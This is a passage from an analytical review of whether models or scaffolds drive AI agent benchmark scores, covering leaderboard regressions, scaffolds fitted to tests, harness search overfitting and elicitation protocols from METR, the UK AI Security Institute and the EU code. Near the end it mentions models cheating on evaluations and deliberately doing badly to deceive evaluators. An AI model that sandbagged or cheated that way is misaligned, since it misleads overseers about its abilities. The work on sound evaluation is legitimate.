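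Zhang and colleagues report that the ratio was 8.72 in the first run and 6.76 in the second, but both runs used the same 100 tasks, so their agreement doesn't show how much the ratio depends on the choice of tasks. The two runs are also surprisingly alike, with each of the nine pairings scoring within 1 point of its first result in the second run. In Liu and Han's experiments on SWE-bench Verified, rerunning one model in an unchanged scaffold changed the outcome of 6 to 8% of tasks. At that rate, the difference between two runs of 100 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. More repetitions would show whether these agents are that stable. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, includes a separate term in its decomposition for variation between repeated runs, so this noise isn't counted as interaction.

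For the same reason, the paper's evidence that model and scaffold interact is weaker than it looks. It counts six reversals in nine comparisons, where a reversal means that one model leads another in one scaffold and trails it in a second. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, or one attempt in 200. If the models were equally good and their order in each scaffold were random, we would expect 4.5 reversals.

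### Many changes in each scaffold

Even where the grid shows a real scaffold effect, the effect can't be attributed to one component, because each scaffold changes many things at once. H₂ shortens the history and retrieves relevant parts of it, offers fewer tools with briefer descriptions, explains errors more clearly, retries failed tool calls, parses the model's output more leniently and rejects empty solutions. Its average solve rate was 4.8 points higher than H₁'s. H₃ then adds self-checks after every step, checks for drift from the task, detection of repeated actions, full validation of outputs and a way to return to an earlier state. Its solve rate was another 5.2 points higher.

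From the agents' logs, Zhang and colleagues conclude that H₂ helped mainly by keeping the model on a narrower path, and H₃ by checking work and avoiding new bugs. They describe cases where H₃'s checks caught failed edits and ineffective test commands that H₂ had let pass. Verification is therefore a plausible cause, but we can't tell from the logs how many of those tasks the agent would have solved without the checks. The more tolerant reading of outputs may also explain part of the first gain. Removing H₃'s additions one at a time would take five more scaffolds, and Zhang and colleagues name single-layer ablations as the next step.

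The step limit may have inflated the first gain, because a scaffold that saves steps looks better under a tight limit than under a generous one. Every agent had 50 steps, and in the logs H₁ often found a plausible fix but ran out of steps. When Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the simple mini-SWE-agent scaffold on 45 hard tasks, it took 141 steps.

Extra computation doesn't explain GPT-5.4's results, though. The model used 18.9 million tokens in H₁ but only 9.7 million in H₂ and 10.0 million in H₃, the two better scaffolds.

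### Finished products instead of built-up scaffolds

Scaffolds that people use may differ less than H₁ and H₃ do. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode to test whether switching scaffolds changed more outcomes than rerunning the same one. On the 45 hard tasks, rerunning the same scaffold changed 13% of outcomes at the median, and so did switching scaffolds. Switching models changed 26%. Averaged over the seven models, no scaffold was detectably better than another.

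Some pairings of model and scaffold did show large effects, in opposite directions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's solve rate on 445 tasks was 8 to 9 points lower than those of the other two scaffolds. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, its solve rate on the hard tasks was 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent's.

Liu and Han found a missing feature in OpenCode that probably contributes to its loss with Qwen. When the model's reply exceeded the length limit, Claude Code asked it to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the tasks where this had happened, OpenCode succeeded in 99 of 146 attempts, up from 86. This is the right experiment because it changes only one setting, but the improvement falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.076). The 13 extra successes add about 1.5 points over two runs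 of all 445 tasks, so interrupted replies may explain only part of the deficit.

*Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a comparison of 66 pairings of model and scaffold, describes a similar pattern. GPT models do well in a very simple scaffold because they set time limits on most of their commands, while Kimi benefits from a scaffold that catches mistakes such as a missing time limit. The interaction can also depend on the type of task. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compares vendors' own scaffolds with a neutral one on 80 coding tasks and finds no clear average advantage for either. With Claude Opus 4.8, however, the type of scaffold that scored higher on one kind of work scored lower on another, and the effect of switching scaffolds differed by 33 points between the two (95% interval 10 to 57).

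### The evidence from leaderboards

Public leaderboards cover many more models and scaffolds than these experiments do, but nobody paired them at random. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), Kapoor and colleagues ran the same models in a general scaffold and in scaffolds built for particular benchmarks. They excluded one scaffold that had leaked test examples to the model. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small subset of SWE-bench Verified. Some gaps are large. For example, Zhang and colleagues cite HAL scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 of 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the general scaffold.

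On a benchmark of web tasks, Claude models did better in the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost nine times as much as SeeAct with GPT-5, though their accuracy was within two points. Both the model and the scaffold differ in that comparison, so it can't show which caused the difference in cost.

On CORE-Bench Hard, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page lists the model at 42.2% in the benchmark's own scaffold and 33.3% in the general one. The leaderboard's *Claude Code* page lists Opus 4.5 at 77.8% in that scaffold and Claude Opus 4.1 at 42.2%. Moving Opus 4.5 from the benchmark's own scaffold to Claude Code therefore raised its score by 36 points, and replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 in Claude Code raised the score by the same amount. Someone who quotes only one of these comparisons could credit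 the whole improvement to the scaffold or to the model. Grading may also have contributed, since the leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page notes that Claude Code's lead was especially large after a few grading errors were corrected manually.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to divide the credit statistically, using HAL results for 18 models. They fitted a regression of the form

- log-odds of the score = benchmark effect + b × log(price) + model effects or scaffold effects

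The log-odds of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, a gain from 94% to 95% is larger than one from 50% to 51%. Benchmark and price alone explained about half the variation (an adjusted R² of 0.519, which corrects for the number of terms). Adding scaffold effects raised the adjusted R² more than adding model effects did, and Gundlach and colleagues conclude that scaffolds explain more of the variation in their data than models do.

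The regression favours that answer in two ways. First, strong models usually cost more to run, so holding price constant removes part of the difference between models before the model effects enter the regression. That is appropriate for measuring value for money, which is how Gundlach and colleagues describe their result, but not for measuring ability. Second, most scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so a scaffold's estimated effect can fit that benchmark. Each model appears on many benchmarks and gets a single average effect, even if it is good at coding and poor at browsing.

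Gundlach and colleagues point out that the results are also measured against HAL's general scaffold, so a weaker baseline would have made the other scaffolds look better. They report that model rankings changed considerably between scaffolds. On GAIA, two models kept their relative order in a second scaffold only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the orders were unrelated. On CORE-Bench Hard, the rankings in Claude Code and in the benchmark's own scaffold were negatively related, but HAL lists only four models in Claude Code, so this could easily be due to chance.

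They also warn that their data are too coarse to separate the contributions of tools, memory, prompts and other components. The scaffold effect in this regression combines everything in the scaffold, including extra attempts and money spent on tuning, so even a perfect estimate of it would not show that any one part raised the score.

### The same leaderboard with two different answers

*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) shows how much the answer depends on which runs an analyst includes. It treats an agent's ability as the sum of a model effect, a scaffold effect and an effect specific to their pairing, and accounts for each task's difficulty.

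| Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 overlapping | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |

Of the 111 models on the SWE-bench leaderboard, 93 appear in only one scaffold. When a model and a scaffold appear only together, no statistical method can separate their effects, and the split between them depends mostly on the method's assumptions. The scaffold's share falls from 38% to 14% when the analysis is limited to runs where every model appears in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold has at least two models. Only 35 runs meet that condition, so the 95% interval is wide, from 2% to 39%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, far more of the models appear in several scaffolds, and the scaffold's share is 8%.

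Bulut also found two SWE-bench runs whose task-by-task files contradicted their reported scores. One run's summary listed 69.6% of the tasks as solved, but its file listed none. Including these two runs would have increased the estimated pair variance more than fivefold, so a few broken records, like Starace's software fault, can look like a strong interaction.

These shares don't refute Zhang and colleagues, whose thesis covers only leading models of similar ability. The SWE-bench runs span three years of progress, so the differences between models are large. The shares also depend on the unit of analysis. Gringras decomposed the variance in 60,112 single answers to safety questions, where most of the variation is between one answer and the next, and found a negligible average scaffold effect. The interaction between scaffold and benchmark was about three times larger, but still only 1.5%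 of the variance. A percentage of variance applies only to the collection of models, scaffolds and tasks it was calculated from.

### Is the pair the only meaningful unit?

Some researchers conclude that trying to separate models from scaffolds is a mistake. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a coding scaffold a package that shortens old tool results and responds when the agent stalls. When there was little room in the context, the package raised an unchanged model's scores on three benchmarks, and Lewis argues that evaluations should test the model and scaffold as a unit. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, draws the same conclusion from an 11-point gain after changing the scaffold, compared with gains of 5 to 6 points after changing the model.

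The argument has merit because users never receive a model without a scaffold, and companies may train a model inside the scaffold they sell. If the best scaffold for Gemini is a poor one for Haiku, then neither the effect of a scaffold nor the ability of a model has a single value.

Zhang and colleagues reply that this is right for deployment but not for comparing models. A customer can buy the pair with the best score without knowing why it scored best. But someone who ranks models from a leaderboard is drawing a conclusion about one part of each pair, which requires either the same scaffold for every model or a grid that varies both models and scaffolds. Crediting a new tool with a gain requires the same kind of control. If the parts interact, such claims depend on the other part, but they are still meaningful. An experimenter can likewise measure the effect of self-review with a test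 tool present, even though the two interact.

Bulut's results also show that much of a model's ability carries over between scaffolds. For 25 models on Terminal-Bench, Bulut estimated each model's effect from runs outside Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference scaffold. These estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the models' ability in Terminus 2. Bulut also predicted the score of a left-out run from other runs of the same model and other runs of the same scaffold, with an average error of 4.1 points. Using only the model's average score in its other runs gave an error of 4.9 points, so knowing the scaffold added little.

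Even when the average error is 4 points, some pairings can be unusually bad, such as Qwen and OpenCode, so a buyer has good reason to test the exact pair before relying on it. A developer who wants to fix the pairing has to find out which part of the scaffold works badly with that model.

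## Scaffolds fitted to the test

A scaffold can be fitted to a particular benchmark, not only to a particular model. It may contain answers to the test tasks, its developers may have tuned it on those tasks, or it may supply knowledge of the test's format that is useless elsewhere. In each case the component responsible does raise the score, so even a careful ablation will show a gain. Detecting the problem requires other evidence, such as what the component contains or how well it works on new tasks.

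### Test examples in a demonstration file

In December 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard removed a scaffold called TAU-bench Few Shot from its results on τ-bench's airline tasks. The scaffold gave the model a file of demonstrations that, according to the leaderboard's *TAU-bench Airline* page, contained examples from the test set. Kapoor and colleagues found the leak after spending a significant amount on running the agent. They found it by using language models to analyse the agents' logs, because their runs had produced 2.5 billion tokens in total, too many to read by hand.

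An invented example shows why an ordinary ablation would not have been enough. Suppose the file covers 20 of 50 test tasks. With the file, the agent solves 90% of those 20 and 40% of the rest, for a total of 30 tasks, or 60%. Without it, the agent solves 40% of all 50. The leave-one-out effect is then 20 points, and repeating the runs would only make that estimate more precise. An inert control with irrelevant text of the same length would also score about 40%, because the file's content is what helps. These results would be correct for the 50 tasks, but the file would not help the agent with a new customer.

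A better control would replace the leaked examples with similar ones from outside the test set. Any remaining gain would come from showing the model how to do the task.

### The two setups for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize launched it in March 2026 with 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces the benchmark, describes an extreme example of a scaffold that contains the answers. ARC Prize released this scaffold, which scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves. The paper also warns against "domain-specific overfitting", where a scaffold contains strategies for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. Such a scaffold could do well even on hidden games without being better at anything else. ARC Prize therefore uses hidden games and a short, general prompt for official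 scores.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter, a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the Standard harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers the previous version of the model, describes both setups. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the visible notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a long history to make room for more. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both setups at six levels of reasoning effort.

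| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The adapter cost less than the standard setup at every effort level, so extra computation can't explain the gap. At maximum effort, it cost $17,332, compared with $26,098. The gap also depends heavily on effort. Perhaps a model that thinks for longer writes better notes or can work out again what it has forgotten, although the result with no reasoning doesn't fit this pattern.

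GPT-6.2's gap of 29.7 points shows that it plays better when it can keep its reasoning and a summary of its history. The gap doesn't mean that it failed 30% of the games in the standard setup, because the score also depends on how many actions the agent takes. The score for a completed level is the human baseline's number of actions divided by the agent's, squared, so an agent that finished every level with 20% more actions than the baseline would score about 70%. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run per test, so neither score comes with a measure of how much it varies between runs.

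The gap also does not show that the adapter is fitted to the test, since neither of its features contains anything about these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex use the same two features, and that OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. The adapter is fitted to the model, which makes it useful for estimating what the model can do in a product. ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models through the same interface. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage with visible notes alone.

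OpenAI had tested the two features on the public games in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and switching to compaction raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut output tokens to about a sixth. But OpenAI reports only the joint effect, so we can't tell how much of the 25-point gain came from each feature, just as we can't separate the effect of Anthropic's think tool from that of its prompt. OpenAI looked into the setup because the original score was surprisingly low. A developer that investigates only its disappointing scores will tend to miss the faults that help its models.

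The benefit extends beyond OpenAI's models. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with a provider adapter and 49.8% without one. The setup can also change which model ranks first. On the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2% and leads GPT-6.2.

Comparisons between models can mislead if they mix setups. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%, but GPT-5.6's score comes from the standard setup and GPT-6's from the adapter. With the standard setup for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, so the newer model made a large difference without the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly points out how much GPT-6's score depends on the setup, but its headline overstates this.

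### Held-out patients for a clinical agent

A scaffold that does better on public tasks than on hidden ones may be overfitted, or the public tasks may be easier. ARC Prize's documents conflict on how hard the public ARC-AGI-3 games are. The paper describes them as easier than the hidden games, while a later testing policy describes them as harder than the set ARC Prize uses for commercial models. Running an untuned scaffold on both the public and hidden tasks helps show how much of the gap comes from difficulty.

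Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asclepius*, made this comparison with an agent that runs a simulated emergency department for six hours. They started from a baseline scaffold with a hand-written operating manual and added three components:

- a skills library, which lists treatments and doses;
- subagents, which choose the next patient, form a diagnosis and check that the treatment is complete;
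- a self-evolving manual, which a separate agent rewrites after reading the records of earlier shifts.

An agent rewrote the manual ten times using six batches of twelve patients, and Yuan and colleagues kept the version that scored best on those batches. They held out four other batches, which the agent never saw. A language model graded each patient's care from 1 to 5.

| Scaffold | Six search batches | Four held-out batches |
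|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.81 | 3.78 |
| With skills library | 3.93 | 3.91 |
| With subagents | 3.76 | 3.97 |
| With self-evolving manual | 4.08 | 3.82 |
| All three | 4.17 | 3.97 |

Over all ten batches, the self-evolving manual raised the score more than any other single component, by 0.18, compared with 0.12 for the skills library and 0.04 for the subagents. But most of that gain came from the batches used to write and select the manual. On the held-out batches, the manual added only 0.04, while the subagents alone added 0.19, as much as all three components together. The baseline scored about the same on both sets of batches, so they seem to be equally difficult. Adding the evolved manual to a scaffold that already had the other two components raised the score by 0.12 over all batches and by 0.02 on the held-out ones, but neither gain was statistically significant.

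Chance may explain part of the reversal, because each scaffold ran only once on each batch and the held-out set has just 48 patients. The subagents' effect went from −0.05 on the search batches to +0.19 on the held-out batches, although the search never changed their instructions. That rise is as large as the fall in the manual's effect. The new ranking, with the subagents first, is therefore no more reliable than the old one.

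Even so, the manual was probably partly overfitted. Choosing the best of several versions favours lucky ones, and the rewrites added guidance on 13 kinds of case, such as blood clots in the lungs. This guidance may be sound medicine, but it helps only when those cases come up. Yuan and colleagues had told the rewriting agent to respond only to failures that affected at least three patients, and to leave out facts about particular patients. These rules make it harder to copy answers into the manual, but the manual could still cover the search patients' illnesses better than other people's. The best held-out evidence is for the whole system, whose score for carrying out critical treatments rose from 2.90 to 3.54 (p = 0.024).

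### Automated search

Some programs now search for better scaffolds in this way by rewriting all of the code, not just a manual. In Meta-Harness, a coding agent reads the code, scores and logs of earlier scaffolds and writes a new one, which the program tests. *HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the versions in a tree. It usually develops a high-scoring version further, but sometimes favours one it has explored less, so that the search doesn't depend on a single line of improvements.

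Automated search makes overfitting more likely because the coding agent can build task details from the logs into the next version of the scaffold. The search also tests many candidates, so luck inflates the best score, as it does when a developer picks the best of several prompt formats.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, criticise earlier studies, including the one that introduced Meta-Harness, for searching for scaffolds and reporting results on the same benchmark. They ran a search method called AHE with three models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. When the search could use the benchmark's tests, the scaffold it chose solved 69.7% of the tasks in one attempt, a small gain over the initial scaffold's 67.6% even though the search had used the same tasks. When a task could be attempted five times and counted as solved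 if any attempt passed the tests, the initial scaffold solved 82.0% and the evolved scaffolds solved 79.0%. Without access to the tests, the search lowered the average score slightly, from 68.2% to 67.4%. They also report that the evolved scaffolds generalised poorly to held-out tasks.

Their results on games were more favourable. A search that adapted the scaffold to each ARC-AGI-3 game scored 80% higher, in relative terms, than repeated attempts with a fixed scaffold and the same budget. This shows that rewriting a scaffold can be a good way to learn a particular game, but not that the resulting scaffold would help with another one.

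Using separate tasks for the search and the final test limits these problems. Hong and colleagues used about a third of each benchmark for the search and kept the rest for a final test. In their PRISM experiments, Zhao and colleagues divided the tasks into three sets. The search used "repair" tasks to propose changes and "gate" tasks to choose among them, and the researchers used the "scorecard" tasks only once, after the search. The gate keeps the search from accepting a change merely because it fixes the failures that prompted it. The final measurement still needs new tasks, because the search picks the winner by its gate score. If the developers revise the scaffold after seeing the scorecard result, the scorecard becomes part of the tuning too.

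With this protocol, PRISM gained 10.1 points on simulated telecom support, in addition to its gains on shop tasks and function calling. Zhao and colleagues also repeated the search with different repair tasks and found that some search methods occasionally produced large gains but could select brittle changes. One successful search is therefore weak evidence that the search method is reliable.

HarnessFlow's best scaffolds averaged 74.2% on the search tasks and 69.5% on the test tasks. Some of the difference probably arose because the scaffolds were chosen for search scores that were partly luck, but the two sets of tasks may also differ in difficulty. The gain on the test tasks, 10.9 points over the initial scaffolds, is more informative.

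### Transfer to other benchmarks

Splitting one benchmark in two can't show whether a scaffold merely fits the test's format, because both halves share that format. That takes a different benchmark. Hong and colleagues' results include a partial test, because they ran general coding scaffolds, such as Codex and OpenHands, on all six of their benchmarks. Every run used GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows the difference in points from each benchmark's own reference agent. Meta-Harness and HarnessFlow instead searched for a new scaffold on each benchmark.

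| Benchmark | Codex | OpenHands | Meta-Harness | HarnessFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | +11.9 | +7.9 | +10.6 | +17.9 |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | +1.2 | −5.7 | +4.8 | +8.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | +18.4 | +17.8 | +18.5 | +21.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | +2.3 | +1.6 | +4.2 | +4.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | +1.6 | +0.1 | +1.7 | +8.3 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | +1.9 | +2.5 | +1.8 | +4.2 |
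| Average | +6.2 | +4.0 | +6.9 | +10.9 |

Codex outscored the reference agent on every benchmark, though several of its gains are small compared with the variation between runs. Its average gain is close to that of Meta-Harness and more than half that of HarnessFlow. So a good general scaffold can provide much of the improvement without a search on the benchmark, although Codex's developers may have tuned it on similar coding tasks. All four scaffolds gained about 18 to 22 points on WebShop, which suggests that the reference agent is weak there.

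HarnessFlow's remaining lead over Codex, 4.7 points on average, could come from generally useful ideas or from fitting each benchmark. Testing the scaffold it found for each benchmark on the other five would help separate these two explanations.

ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds around three of the public ARC-AGI-3 games, then tested these scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. With Claude Opus 4.6, one of them, the Duke harness, raised the score on a version of the game TR87 from 0% to 97.1%, but left it at 0% on another game, BP35. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. But TR87 was not one of the three games, so the scaffold did transfer to at least one new game, and the evidence suggests only that transfer is unreliable.

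Entrants in the ARC-AGI-3 competition also had difficulty predicting results on hidden games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* describes a prize-winning entry whose author found that tests on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results. The entry's best run had all its extra machinery switched off.

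## How evaluators check that a scaffold is good enough

Fitting a scaffold to a test can make an agent look better than it is. People who test models for dangerous abilities worry more that a weak scaffold will make a model look less capable than it is. Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, scaffolds or further training. Moving Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Code raised its score on CORE-Bench Hard by 36 points, which suggests how much an evaluator could miss by running only one scaffold.

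*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would. Evaluators can't try every possible scaffold, but they can compare theirs with scaffolds that other people have worked hard to improve.

### METR's scaffolds against Claude Code and Codex

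METR, a non-profit AI safety organisation, summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR fits a logistic curve to an agent's results on more than a hundred software tasks and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

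Most of these measurements use one of two general scaffolds, ReAct or Triframe. ReAct is the loop that Starace and Gringras also tested. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The agent then takes only the highest-rated action.

Sceptics asked whether models would show longer time horizons in Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. In February 2026, METR reported a test that compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex with its earlier measurements of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Codex is a simple loop with a more sophisticated file editor than ReAct's, while Claude Code can also start subagents to search code or plan. Their prompts are much longer than those in METR's scaffolds and include instructions to keep a to-do list.

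METR estimated uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the existing results and recalculates the time horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

METR also checked whether errors had lowered the scores of the developers' scaffolds. It read the transcripts for tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did far worse than the default scaffold. In some cases the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs. This search was more likely to find errors that hurt Claude Code and Codex than errors that hurt ReAct and Triframe, so it biased the comparison in favour of the developers' scaffolds. The finding that they still did no better is therefore more convincing. METR also had a language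 model scan all the runs for cheating, and a person reviewed the ones it flagged.

The token budget was another possible explanation. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens and GPT-5 had 16 million, whichever scaffold they ran in. METR plotted the score each agent would have had with smaller budgets, counting unfinished runs as failures. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off, so METR reran that agent with 32 million tokens. In a preliminary analysis, the time horizon barely changed, so Claude Code showed no clear advantage over ReAct even with four times the budget. METR was less concerned about the curve for GPT-5 in Codex and did not repeat the test for that agent.

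Judging from the transcripts, some features of the developers' scaffolds seem better suited to working with a human than to autonomous work. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, though no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR suggests that the model may tend not to revisit steps it has marked as done.

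If so, the to-do list could be lowering the score while the subagents raise it, and comparing whole scaffolds would show only their combined effect. Running Claude Code without the list instructions would test this. METR also expects that small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, could make both developers' scaffolds moderately better. Its results apply to these lightly adapted versions of the scaffolds, not to the best scaffold someone could build from them.

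### A tie and the interval around it

"No significant difference" can mean that two scaffolds are equally good or that the experiment was too small to tell them apart. A comparison on ten tasks could also easily produce a bootstrap share of 50.7%. To show equivalence, an evaluator must choose the smallest difference that would matter and show that the confidence interval excludes differences that large, as Gringras did with a 2-point margin.

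METR gives the bootstrap shares in its text but no interval for the difference between scaffolds. The shares do reveal where each interval lies relative to zero. Let r be the developer's scaffold's time horizon divided by that of METR's scaffold, and let s be the standard error of ln r. If the errors in ln r are roughly normal, then

- share of samples in which the developer's scaffold wins = Φ(estimate of ln r / s)

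where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A share of 50.7% puts the estimate at 0.02s, so the 95% interval for ln r runs from −1.94s to +1.98s. A share of 14.5% puts the estimate at −1.06s and the interval from −3.02s to +0.90s. The shares don't reveal s itself, and the conclusion depends on it. The table converts the intervals back into ratios for three assumed values of s, each expressed as the factor by which the measured ratio would typically be off.

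| Assumed typical error | Claude Code ÷ ReAct, Opus 4.5 | Codex ÷ Triframe, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.2 | 0.70 to 1.43 | 0.58 to 1.18 |
| Factor of 1.5 | 0.45 to 2.23 | 0.29 to 1.44 |
| Factor of 2 | 0.26 to 3.94 | 0.12 to 1.87 |

An evaluator worried about under-elicitation needs only the upper limit, because a developer's scaffold doing much worse than METR's is no reason to doubt METR's estimate. If only a doubling of the time horizon would matter, the GPT-5 result rules it out in all three rows, but the Opus 4.5 result does so only if the typical error is below a factor of about 1.4. The Opus 4.5 comparison is therefore weaker evidence that METR's scaffold is good enough, even though it looks more like a tie. The Opus 4.5 result rules out a 25% gain only if the typical error is about 12% or less.

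METR could get the actual interval for r from the same bootstrap samples by calculating r in each sample and reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of the values. This paired comparison would be more precise than comparing separate intervals for the two time horizons.

The interval is probably fairly wide, because METR normally runs each task six times, which reduces the noise between runs but not the noise from the choice of tasks. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More runs would add little information about the first two groups.

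METR concludes that the choice of scaffold "doesn't make a huge difference" for these two models, which is more cautious than calling the scaffolds equal. It also draws on earlier tests of Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, and of Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, none of which showed a major improvement. Several such independent results are better evidence than one, though a combined interval would show how much better.

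The conclusion doesn't extend to every baseline or set of tasks. Opus 4.5's results on CORE-Bench Hard and Starace's results on GAIA show large gaps between scaffolds. METR's ReAct may be a stronger baseline than the scaffolds that scored lower in those comparisons.

A tie between scaffolds is also weak evidence that they are equally good if the tasks are too easy. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model that can solve nearly all of those tasks will score about the same in any competent scaffold, even if one scaffold would help it with harder work.

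### The AI Security Institute's protocol

Evaluators compare finished scaffolds as a check at the end of elicitation. The AI Security Institute has also standardised how its teams carry out elicitation, with a checklist that covers experimental design, record-keeping and writing prompts and scaffolds. The table lists the steps in its published summary and what each would contribute to an ablation.

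| Step | Contribution to an ablation |
|---|---|
| Establish an appropriate baseline | Provides the score that a new component has to beat |
| Identify a specific type of analysis | Makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards |
| Conduct a pilot study | Finds faults and helps decide how many runs to make |
| Allow for differences between tuning and test data, and avoid leaks | Keeps a component fitted to the tuning tasks from looking generally useful |
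| Report positive and negative results in a consistent format | Keeps failed components in the record |
| Detect and fix egregious failures | Removes faults that could hide or imitate an effect |
| Ensure appropriate use of external tools | Prevents a misused tool from looking useless |
| Exhaust prompting techniques that could help, such as chain-of-thought | None, since the aim is a higher total |

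The first five steps are general standards for a controlled experiment, and an ablation must meet all of them. But the list doesn't include removing a component from the finished scaffold, testing components in combination, or comparing a new part with an inert control. An evaluator could therefore follow every step and find an excellent scaffold without learning which part raised its score.

More detailed guidance came in July 2026 from a network of ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) refers to the UK institute's protocol and recommends dividing the test items into three separate sets:

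- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for trying things by hand and reading the model's answers;
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which evaluators use only for the final score and don't look at during tuning.

The split prevents evaluators from reporting a score inflated by tuning, but it makes the score less precise. If 25 of 100 items are set aside for evaluation, a pass rate of 50% has a standard error of 10 points. The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets matters more. METR reverses the proportions, choosing the scaffold and fixing spurious failures on a small development set, then measuring the time horizon on a larger, separate test set.

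The network also tells evaluators to record what they changed at each step, why they changed it and "how the change affected results". Of everything in the two protocols, this record comes closest to evidence about a single component. The network formally excludes agents from this guidance because scaffold design and reliability raise further problems, but it says the practices also apply to many agent evaluations.

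However, a log of successive changes measures each component's effect in only one order. In the invented coding agent example from the start, an evaluator who adds the test tool first will record a gain of 10 points for the tool and then another 10 for self-review. An evaluator who starts with self-review will record a loss of 4 points and probably discard it, then add the test tool and stop at 50%, without finding that the two together score 60%. The log would be accurate, but the evaluator would have under-elicited the model because the two components interact. Retrying discarded components after each major addition would reduce this risk.

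The logged gains are probably also too large, because evaluators choose changes by their scores on the tuning set. To measure a component's effect without this bias, evaluators could decide in advance which few components to remove, then run the final scaffold on the evaluation set with and without each one.

### The European code

The European Union's guidance on complying with the AI Act includes elicitation. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who may sign the code or show compliance in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect in August 2025, and enforcement was due to start a year later.

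Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to evaluate models with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their techniques have to "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk that the model deceives its evaluators, for example by deliberately doing badly. The examples include adapting the scaffold, tools and computation at test time, as well as further training and prompt engineering. The appendix also sets two minimum standards for elicitation:

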